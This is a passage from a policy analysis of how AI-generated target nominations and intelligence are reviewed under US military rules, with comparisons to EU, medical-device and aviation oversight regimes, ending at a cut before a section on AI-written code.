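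Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group created in 2023 collects the information they need, but Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that the senior officials were still "ultimately making the call" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, and a recent defense act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

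The exemptions matter as much as the rule. Three kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- defenses that an operator supervises and that shoot down incoming attacks on bases, ships or vehicles
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means against equipment, such as some jammers

The exemption for supervised defenses applies to the ship with a missile coming toward it, and the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons applies to the warehouse. If an officer picks the warehouse from a ranked list and a guided missile flies to it, the missile is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. The directive doesn't cover the software that made the list, because the software isn't a weapon. Senior reviewers therefore examine neither the software nor the missile, even if the officer spent only ten seconds on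 the choice.

The directive draws the line here because it is meant to prevent a machine from shooting at the wrong thing before anyone can stop it, and a list can't do that. A working group of senior officials would also be poorly suited to reviewing every update to an intelligence database. But drawing the line here makes sense only if the officer's selection is a real check, and the directive provides no way to find out whether it is.

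CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from detection to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. That would make the targeting software part of a weapon system, but it wouldn't automatically require senior review, because a chain in which a human selects the targets would still count as semi-autonomous. The Pentagon would also have to change the definition of autonomy, as CSIS recommends, or drop the exemption for semi-autonomous systems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update, although he agrees that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

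When Lyngaas asked about the legal guidance for AI in war, a Pentagon official replied that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may be how American forces operate, but it is a misleading description of the directive, which includes a process for officials to approve weapons that need no further human intervention.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by late November, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to current policy. If the Pentagon changes the directive, a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days and give reasons.

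The order's aims suggest where a revision might go. It directed the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would protect American troops, allies and partners if the new version shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgment. Nobody outside the government had seen the new text, so his letter is evidence only of concern in Congress. A rewrite need not change much. The previous revision grew from 15 pages to 24 without adding any major new limits on weapons development, Breaking Defense reported.

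The Pentagon had already revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to fire at and bears more directly on the warehouse. The military approved the new edition in April 2026 without publishing it, but Bloomberg reporters read it and described it in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The edition also has new material on reducing civilian harm. It acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

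The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the changes came out of a multiyear process, and another Pentagon official said that its AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. Both statements are compatible with the chapter, which is about the future. In the warehouse case, an officer who initiates the strike has to find reasons to attack, while one who only monitors has to find reasons to stop an attack already under way, probably with less time. The duties of verification and doubt are no lighter for an officer who monitors, so the file would have to be complete before the machine started the attack.

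### Meaningful human control and the Red Cross

Many governments and campaigners want a stricter standard than "appropriate levels of human judgment". They ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that a British advocacy group brought into the debate in 2013. It has no agreed definition, but most versions require that the user understand the weapon, be able to foresee roughly what it will hit, limit where and for how long it operates, and be able to intervene.

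Under the American policy, officials could approve the drone that hunts for rocket launchers above the railway if the tests went well, the operators understood it and a commander judged the launch lawful. Under most versions of meaningful human control, they would also need to show that the person who launched the drone could tell which vehicles it was likely to attack and could call it back. A drone that searches one rail yard for 20 minutes might meet this standard, but one that searches a province for two days would not.

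American officials have objected to the word "control". A pilot who drops an unguided bomb by eye has complete control over the release but may miss by a hundred meters, while a guided missile corrects its own course and lands where the pilot intended. This is a fair argument against equating control with manual operation. It doesn't address the worry about a weapon that operates across a province for two days, because the person who launches it has no particular target in mind.

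In the warehouse case, a person selects the building, which is enough on paper to satisfy both standards. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has gone further. It wants bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and strict limits on the rest. In its papers on military AI, it treats decision support separately. It accepts that software can help commanders comply with the law, for example by gathering information about civilians, but it wants people to make the legal judgments themselves, with enough time and understanding to question the output. On that view, an approval that merely repeats the machine's answer doesn't count as a human decision.

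The ICRC's position is closer than either slogan to what Article 57 requires of the person approving the warehouse strike. But it is hard to enforce, because outsiders cannot tell a considered approval from an automatic one.

### A British rule that covers decision support

JSP 936, which Britain's Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to AI across British defense, including software that recommends targets and weapons that select them. It sets requirements from design to disposal based on five ethical principles, including human responsibility, understanding and reliability. Each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer to answer for its AI, and riskier projects need approval from higher up. Britain is also a party to Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it.

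If the warehouse software were British, JSP 936 would require someone to assess its risks and name an accountable owner before an analyst used it. Directive 3000.09 has no such requirement for it, although other American documents, such as the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles and a White House framework of October 2024 on national-security AI, cover more than weapons. Because JSP 936 has to suit both a payroll assistant and a targeting platform, its rules tend to be general, and they don't specify how many sources are enough for an officer to approve a strike. It is also internal policy, which a minister can change and a civilian harmed by a strike can't normally enforce.

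### Human oversight in the software acquisition pathway

American policy on AI outside weapons is scattered over many documents, and a program office has to find the relevant ones. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined how well this works for the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying custom software. They invented two programs, one for an AI system and one for conventional software, and traced both through the pathway's planning phase. They recorded whether the written guidance gave explicit, partial or no support each time officials had to write a plan or make a decision.

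The guidance covered cybersecurity and delivering software in small pieces well. Its coverage was weak or missing on where training data came from, which version of a model produced a result, when to retrain, and how to detect a drop in performance. Human oversight appeared mostly in supplementary documents and wasn't built into the plans and reviews that a program office must complete. Lugo and Davis conclude that each office has to interpret the requirements for itself, with inconsistent results, and they recommend a separate track for AI within the pathway.

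The two researchers list 20 documents that acquisition staff may need under the rules as of November 2025, and the list omits Directive 3000.09. This fits the directive's focus on weapons, but an office buying software that recommends targets could follow the whole list without encountering the phrase that officials quote when they describe human judgment in war.

The study's method is limited because the programs are fictional and how much support a document gives is partly a matter of opinion. The study is good evidence about the paperwork, but it doesn't show how well officers review targets, since an office may do far more than the guidance asks or ignore even the explicit parts.

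A Pentagon instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026, treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to review and approve any AI-made change to functions critical for safety or security. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must also record which models and versions they used. The instruction lists what the reviewer should look for, from security holes to subtle bugs. It applies only to AI that helps write software, but it would be a good template for a rule on AI that proposes targets. Such a rule would treat the warehouse nomination as unverified, list what the approver must check and require a record of the model version. The Pentagon has published no such rule, though the unpublished doctrine may contain something like it.

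### Congress and the Geneva talks

Congress could write these requirements into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its version of the defense bill for fiscal 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating its directive, but leaves more of the detail to the department. The association thought it uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate rules.

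The final bill had not been settled in October. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described another provision found only in the Senate version, which would authorize a new military command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and authority to test. Hegseth had ordered preparations for a similar command on September 30, so a command to use these weapons may be in place before any new law limits them.

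The international talks produced even less. Since the 2010s, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. In early September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. News.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht* reports that the Dutch foreign minister counted 128 states in the consensus. The experts' report also set out "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged the convention's November review conference to turn these elements into a treaty within a year.

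Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations, but the conference didn't agree to that. On November 21, it gave states two more years, until 2028, to work on a possible accord, without promising that it would be binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Around 100 states supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a treaty that most members want.

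Such a treaty would probably not cover the warehouse case anyway. Dorsey and colleagues quote a draft definition from December 2025 that covers weapons combined with technology that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". It does not cover software that recommends a building as a target and waits for an officer to agree. The UN General Assembly adopted two broader resolutions on military AI, in 2024 and 2025, but Dorsey and colleagues consider it uncertain what process, if any, will follow.

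## How is AI-produced intelligence checked before anyone relies on it?

An officer who approves a strike on a warehouse relies on someone else's conclusion that it stores rockets. An analyst may have reached that conclusion months earlier for another purpose, such as estimating how many rockets the enemy has left. A strike approval is a yes-or-no decision, whereas an intelligence judgment states how likely something is. American analysts give each judgment a probability and a level of confidence, which reflects how good the evidence is. They can revise the judgment when new evidence arrives, and it may pass through many offices before anyone acts on it.

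Whether a judgment is certain enough depends on how it will be used. On the American scale, "very likely" means 80 to 95%. That is enough for a planner deciding where to point a satellite, but not for a commander who requires 95% before an attack. The analyst can't know who will use the judgment or for what, so anyone who passes it on has to include its stated probability.

Intelligence reports can also be revised long after they are issued. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 finished reports, after an advisory board reviewed hundreds from the previous decade. The agency said the 19 failed to meet its analytic standards and were not politically independent. Whether or not that is right, readers may have relied on some of the reports for years.

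### Directive 203 and an invented report

After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required someone to check whether finished intelligence met analytic standards. The job went to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. It issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and, according to its page *IC Analytic Standards*, approved the standards again in 2015 and 2023. An amendment to ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive's current version, requires agencies to train analysts in the standards every year.

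The directive sets nine standards for analytic method, or tradecraft. According to ODNI's summary, analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. A report written by AI can fail to meet any of these four requirements.

Suppose a language model receives four items about the warehouse: drone video of trucks arriving on three nights, a machine translation of a driver's call about "tubes", a database entry that calls the building a military facility, and a report from an allied intelligence service. It writes:

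> Multiple sources show that the warehouse is very likely a rocket store. Trucks delivered rockets on three nights in March. The building is a known military facility. We have high confidence in this assessment.

The allied service took its information from the same database, so the sourcing is weaker than "multiple sources" suggests. A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets rules for describing sources. *Show Your Work*, from the newsletter pangearesearch, explains that analysts must add an endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a particular judgment depends on one. A model can easily produce endnotes, so a reviewer has to open each cited source, check whether it supports the sentence, and find out where it got its information.

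The model may have written "very likely" only because reports of this kind often use the phrase, so a reader can't take it to mean 80 to 95% unless someone has checked the model's calibration. "High confidence" is even harder to check, because the directive called for confidence levels without defining them, and agencies have used them inconsistently. Confidence should be low in this case because nobody has seen the cargo.

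The second sentence presents a judgment as evidence. The drone filmed trucks, and the rockets are an inference. Anyone who copies that sentence into another report will appear to have an eyewitness account of a rocket delivery.

The report also offers no alternatives, although the tubes could be irrigation pipe. A reviewer could ask the model for some, but *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in June 2026, warns that generative models create many convincing but wrong hypotheses. It adds that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. An alternative is more useful if it comes with a way to test it. If the warehouse is a pipe distributor, for example, loaded trucks should also be leaving for farms.

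A better version would be:

> The warehouse is likely (55–80%) to store rockets. Trucks arrived on three nights, and a driver mentioned "tubes", which could mean rockets or irrigation pipe. Our confidence is low because no source has seen the cargo and the database entry is eight years old.

A commander with a 95% threshold couldn't strike on the basis of this report, but would know what to look for next.

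The CIA plans to use AI for some of this checking. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments and compare drafts with tradecraft standards (Defense One, 2026). Software could probably catch a missing endnote or a judgment without a probability. It would have more trouble detecting that two sources share an origin unless it could trace both back to it. If the same model writes and checks a report, it may miss its own mistakes.

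### Products made without human hands

Some intelligence now reaches its readers without going through an analyst. In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told a conference that his agency was circulating products made by AI from imagery and other location data. Each was labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence).

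Breaking Defense quotes Whitworth as saying that "no human hands" took part in "that particular template and that particular dissemination". ExecutiveGov makes a slightly broader claim, describing the products as untouched by human hands. People presumably still built the models and decided what the models should look for. Whitworth suggested that the NGA was the first of the 18 members of the US intelligence community to use such a label routinely. He also said the president, the defense secretary and combatant commanders needed to understand the label, so he evidently expected the products to reach them.

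The label is useful because it shows that no analyst has looked at the product, but readers also need to know how often the model is wrong about a given kind of object in a given kind of image. The NGA has run a pilot program that could supply those figures. GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development* quotes Whitworth on the program's aim of holding models to the same standards for distinction, accuracy, precision and location error.

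AI has since spread to more of the work. In May 2026 an NGA official said that 85 to 90% of the contracts awarded under Luno, a program that buys unclassified commercial analysis, used some form of AI, and that the share had shocked her (Defense Daily, *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported in April that the CIA had produced its first report without human involvement. Ellis also predicted that CIA officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade, although Government Executive (2026) reported that humans would stay involved in the analysts' work.

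Most products will probably combine human and machine work. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the NGA's associate director for operations, described the process in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* in June 2026. Computer vision runs first and helps the analyst choose which images to look at. The analyst then interprets them, and the agency feeds the analyst's observations back into its AI systems. Because an analyst has worked on a product made this way, it presumably wouldn't carry the label, even though the analyst may never see the images that the software passed over.

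### The October 2024 framework

When Whitworth described the label, a government-wide rule in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) required a warning of that kind. The framework, which the Biden administration issued under a presidential memorandum called NSM-25, also prohibited nine uses of AI. They included removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons, inferring someone's religion from biometric data alone, and tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights. Domestic surveillance later became an issue in the Pentagon's contracts with AI suppliers.

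Two of the prohibitions were conditional. Under one, agencies could not circulate a report based solely on AI outputs without a warning clear enough for readers to recognize this. The rule was sensible but had an obvious gap. If an analyst corrects one date in the warehouse report, it is arguably no longer based "solely" on AI, so the agency can drop the warning even though nobody has checked the claim about rockets. A rule that required the warning unless a person had verified each main judgment would be harder to evade with a token edit.

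The framework also barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, or to determine whether noncombatants were present, unless they met two conditions. They had to test the system rigorously for well-defined uses throughout its life, and trained people responsible for such estimates had to oversee it with "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

Suppose a model counts 12 people in the warehouse yard. If engineers had tested it only on open desert, the framework would have required new tests before anyone used it in a city. The person overseeing the estimate would also need to consider people the camera can't see, such as the night shift inside. The framework set no maximum error rate, so an agency had to decide how accurate the model had to be.

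Other uses were "high-impact", so agencies could go ahead only with extra safeguards. The category covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks, including to safety or human rights. Examples included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist when this could affect the person's safety, and using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence. The list was not exhaustive, and it did not include software that nominates buildings. The general definition would seem to cover such software if a commander relied mainly on its nomination of the warehouse. The framework therefore probably covered targeting software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

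For high-impact uses, agencies had to:

- weigh the expected benefits against the risks, and not use the AI if the benefits didn't clearly outweigh them
- document where the data came from and how good they were, as far as practicable
- test the system in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have it evaluated by someone outside the development team
- train operators in its limits and take steps against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt

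An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for a year at a time, for example if following it would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days, and departments had to publish yearly totals. The waivers didn't cover the prohibited uses.

### Is the framework still in force?

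The Biden administration's framework for carrying out a section of National Security Memorandum-25 is almost certainly no longer in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June order that also called for a new Directive 3000.09, "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". It doesn't name the framework, but guidance written to carry out NSM-25 would very likely count as "associated guidance".

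Trump ordered a replacement policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, by early September. It was to follow the rules for civilian agencies as closely as appropriate. The administration does not appear to have published it by late November, though a restricted version may exist, since the memorandum also called for a classified annex. No known government-wide rule currently requires AI-only reports to carry a warning, and no known rule replaces the conditions on AI casualty estimates. Individual agencies may have kept their own rules. The law of armed conflict still applies to the estimates, and Directive 203 still applies to the reports because its authority comes from separate laws and orders.

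Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum makes AI governance more cautious. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says it only pays lip service to rights and privacy law. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) sees it as one of two June directives that point to a more cautious approach. The memorandum requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and it holds commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. But on the review of intelligence, EPIC has the better case so far, because these are general aims, while the framework set specific duties. The missing policy could restore some of those duties.

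The Department of Homeland Security has loosened its AI directive, which covers its intelligence offices, to let its chief AI officer grant exceptions even for prohibited uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Any exception must still comply with government-wide policy, so the effect on intelligence work depends partly on what replaces the framework. A White House task force on AI, which has 120 days to report, may lead to more changes. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported in October that the task force's leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose office is also responsible for Directive 203.

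### How a label loses its date, source and doubt

Directive 203 governs analytic products, and a database entry may not count as one. But the claim in the invented report that the warehouse was "a known military facility" came from a database. The table traces that label, which is also invented, starting with the analyst who first wrote it.

| Record | What a reader sees |
|---|---|
| Analyst's report, 2018 | Likely military storage; low confidence; one informant and one picture of guards |
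| Site database | Function: military. Date: 2018. Source: report number |
| Regional target list | Function: military facility. Last updated: March 2026 |
| Map on the commander's screen | Military facility |
| AI-written report | "Known military facility" |

This can happen without anyone being careless. The site database offers a menu of "military", "civilian" and "unknown", so the analyst picks the closest and the word "likely" disappears. When software copies the entry to the target list, it transfers only the fields the two databases share, and it replaces the date of the evidence with the date of the transfer. The map has room for a symbol and two words. The language model then adds "known", because all the records available to it agree. Free-text notes are especially easy to lose in such transfers, which is one reason to ask what happened to an analyst's 2019 note about the Minab site.

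A reviewer checking the nomination looks up the warehouse in the target list and finds "military facility, last updated March 2026". This entry is a copy of the label under review, so it isn't independent confirmation. Staff relied on a similar check before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Automation bias can make the problem worse, but even an alert, skeptical reviewer could miss it because nothing on the screen gives a reason for doubt.

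Many labels can become wrong through age alone. If 5% of military buildings in the area change use each year, about a third of the labels that were right in 2018 will be wrong by 2026.

Copies can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the warehouse is equally likely to hold rockets or flour before anyone checks the records, and that a rocket store is three times as likely as an ordinary warehouse to have a "military facility" entry. One entry raises the chance of rockets to 75%. If the reviewer counts the target list, the allied report and the AI-written report as three independent confirmations, the odds become 27 to 1, or about 96%. That exceeds the commander's 95% threshold, although the evidence still supports only 75%. The feedback that Baker described at the NGA carries this risk if an observation goes back into the system without a record of what it was based on. With that record,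 the feedback could help analysts find and correct old entries.

Target databases could adopt safeguards already required for reports and software. Under the sourcing directive, an analyst who substantially changes the description of an intelligence source must say so and give a reason. The same rule could apply when someone changes a database entry from "likely military storage" to "military". The Pentagon's instruction on AI-written code requires teams to record significant datasets so that others can trace them, MeriTalk reported. A target record could likewise keep a link to the original evidence, its probability, and the date someone last observed the site, separate from the date of the last edit.

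Warehouses, offices and small compounds change hands more easily than airbases, so a force needs to recheck the ones it is thinking of attacking. It doesn't need to give every label an expiry date. An airbase recorded in 2018 is almost certainly still an airbase, and no force probably has enough analysts to re-examine every old entry. If the records kept the date of the last observation, software could list every building nominated as a target that nobody had looked at for a year.

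## How do these standards compare with those for commercial and civil AI?

Regulators set stricter requirements for the software used by online shops, banks, hospitals and airlines as the possible harm to other people grows, much as the threshold formula would suggest. They seldom require a person to check every output. For the most dangerous systems, they rely mainly on evidence gathered before release and on outside investigations of failures, whereas armed forces rely mainly on the person who approves the strike.

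### Product recommendations and loans

When a shop's software suggests a blender, nobody reviews the suggestion before the customer sees it. Engineers typically show two versions of the software to different customers and keep the one that sells more, and no regulator requires other evidence before release. Customers can ignore the suggestion, and in the European Union they can also require the shop to stop using their personal data for marketing. The shop doesn't have to report a bad suggestion or pay for it, because the loss is trivial.

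The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have an outside auditor check every year whether they follow its rules, including those on recommendation software. This is a surprisingly heavy duty for software whose individual mistakes hardly matter, but small effects on tens of millions of people add up.

Being refused a loan can leave someone without a home, so lenders face more rules. Bank supervisors expect them to test a scoring model on past loans before using it. The applicant's main protection in Europe is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they seriously affect someone. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person's express consent, necessity for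 a contract, and authorization by law. A lender that relies on consent or a contract must still let the applicant get a person to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Lenders have no general duty to report wrong refusals to a regulator, but applicants harmed by a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation.

In 2023, the EU's highest court made it harder for lenders to avoid the GDPR's rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk sign whatever the software recommends. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Under the same test, a score of 0.95 for "rocket store" would count as an automated decision if the commander drew strongly on it, even though an officer had signed the approval. The GDPR doesn't cover targeting, and no court has applied the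 test to it.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that an early compromise draft by the member states had dropped the change. The states approved their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, but Parliament had not yet adopted its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). A summary of the states' position in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) doesn't mention Article 22. The existing text applies until the negotiators agree on a law.

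### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has separate rules for "high-risk" AI, a category that includes most credit scoring and many medical devices. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires developers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but this requirement is weak because someone can know about the bias and still accept a wrong answer.

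A targeting platform could probably meet most of these requirements. Maven's users can reject a nomination, and the Pentagon could train them to know the software's limits. The EU's rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera, would be harder to meet. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each of them misses one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. No published American rule requires two separate verifications before a strike. But the EU rule has a large exception, since national or EU law can waive the second check for police, border control and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

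Article 14 is also not yet in full effect. An amending law kept the article but postponed the duties for high-risk AI. That law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. In July, the National Law Review reported the new dates as December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI built into regulated products.

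### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes bandages and tongue depressors, and most devices in this class need no review before sale. Most AI that reads scans falls in class II, where the manufacturer usually has to show that a device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial. Class III includes pacemakers and other devices that keep people alive or could do them serious harm. Their manufacturers normally need FDA approval based on scientific evidence, usually including trials on patients.

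A doctor normally reviews each result from a medical AI device, and a patient who doubts it can ask for a second opinion. If a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, the manufacturer must tell the FDA, generally within 30 days. The FDA can also inspect the factory. Injured patients can sue, but in 2008 the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over class III devices that had passed the full approval process. Patients therefore have some of the weakest rights to compensation when they are injured by the most strictly tested devices.

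Two parts of this system would help with targeting software. The first is the rule on which software counts as a medical device. A program that advises doctors can be exempt from FDA regulation if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the program. A program that analyzes medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption, however carefully the doctor checks the result. By analogy, the model that puts yellow boxes around trucks would need outside approval even though an analyst confirms every box.

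The FDA also partly addresses the problem of updates. Since 2022 it has been able to approve a plan for future changes together with the device, so a manufacturer that retrains its model within the plan doesn't need a new application. Military lawyers could copy this approach for targeting models.

### Aircraft software

Aviation regulators set numerical limits. An airliner's manufacturer has to work out what would happen if each system failed, and the permitted frequency depends on the answer:

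| Result of the failure | Permitted frequency |
|---|---|
| Major: heavy strain on the crew, possible injuries | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion flight hours |

The last figure comes from a rough calculation. Regulators started from a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of those accidents caused by faulty systems. They therefore allowed one accident per 10 million hours from all systems combined. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that limit equally among them.

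Manufacturers can't confirm by flying that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours. If a system runs for n hours without a failure, this shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. To demonstrate the required rate, an aircraft would have to fly for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. For software, engineers therefore follow an industry standard, DO-178C, instead of trying to calculate a probability. It has 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would have a minor effect. For the most critical software, someone other than the author has to verify much of the work. A model that learned from examples fits this method badly, because engineers can't trace everything it does to a written requirement.

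Pilots can override some automated flight systems, but nobody reviews each command the software sends to the tail. Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of counting on a person to catch a failure. Boeing assumed crews would recognize and counter a malfunction of the plane's automatic trim system within seconds. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, crews couldn't regain control, and 346 people died.

Airlines and manufacturers must promptly report specified failures to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. Passengers can't appeal a software decision in flight. On international flights, an airline must compensate proven losses of up to about $200,000 for each passenger killed or injured, even if it was not at fault.

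An armed force could set an error budget in the same way. Suppose it will accept one misidentified building in 1,000 strikes and counts ten ways to misidentify one, such as an old database entry or a bad translation. Each type of error could then occur only once in 10,000 strikes. To show that a model meets that limit, testers would need to run it on about 30,000 cases with known answers and find no mistakes. They could probably collect that many pictures of trucks, but not that many examples of warehouses with verified contents.

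### High-impact AI in American civil agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office (OMB), sets the minimum rules for American civil agencies. It calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. A reviewer who took no part in developing the system must check the assessment for gaps, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it and train its operators. People affected by a decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

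AI can count as high-impact under the budget office's memorandum whether or not a person oversees the decision. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, exempts a weapon from senior review if a person selects the target. The memorandum's approach is better for decision support, because having a reviewer doesn't show that the review works.

The memorandum presumes that AI used for an attack that could seriously injure people is high-impact. But it doesn't apply to AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes military command and intelligence systems. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the high-impact rules, although OMB encourages them to follow the practices. A footnote refers readers to other policies for national security systems, including Directive 3000.09, but that directive doesn't cover software that nominates buildings as targets.

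The legal definition of a national security system excludes routine administrative software such as payroll and personnel programs. Under M-25-21, if the Pentagon used AI as a principal basis for setting a civilian employee's pay, the system would need an impact assessment, and the employee should get a human review. Neither would apply to the software that nominated the warehouse as a target.

The civil rules also have weaknesses. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement on much the same grounds as under the 2024 national-security framework. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Limited pilot projects are exempt, although agencies should follow the rules where practicable. FedScoop, a government-technology news site, reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had moved a license-plate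 tracking tool back to pilot status without giving a reason. ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), had said the tool became operational in September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's entries on safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". The memorandum gives the public no right to enforce its requirements.

DHS went further in September 2026, when it revised its AI policy, Directive 139-08, to let its chief AI officer waive even the policy's prohibitions. The officer must consult other officials and record the technical and operational reasons. A waiver can't override the law, so the change matters little for the prohibitions in the January 2025 version that largely repeat existing law, such as the one on unlawful mass surveillance described by CDO Magazine. It could matter more for the ban on relying solely on AI for arrests, searches or denials of benefits,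 which DHS retained. The officer could presumably now permit an arrest based on AI alone where no other law or policy requires a second source of evidence.

MeriTalk reports that the revision also narrowed the requirement for human oversight from AI used for any significant or final decision to high-impact uses only. Under the new version, using AI for translation doesn't count as relying solely on AI. That is reasonable for a routine letter, but if the only evidence against someone is a message that a machine mistranslated, the officer who reads the translation is still relying on the machine. M-25-21 presumes that translation is high-impact when the translated exchange directly informs an agency decision.

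### AI-written code at the Pentagon

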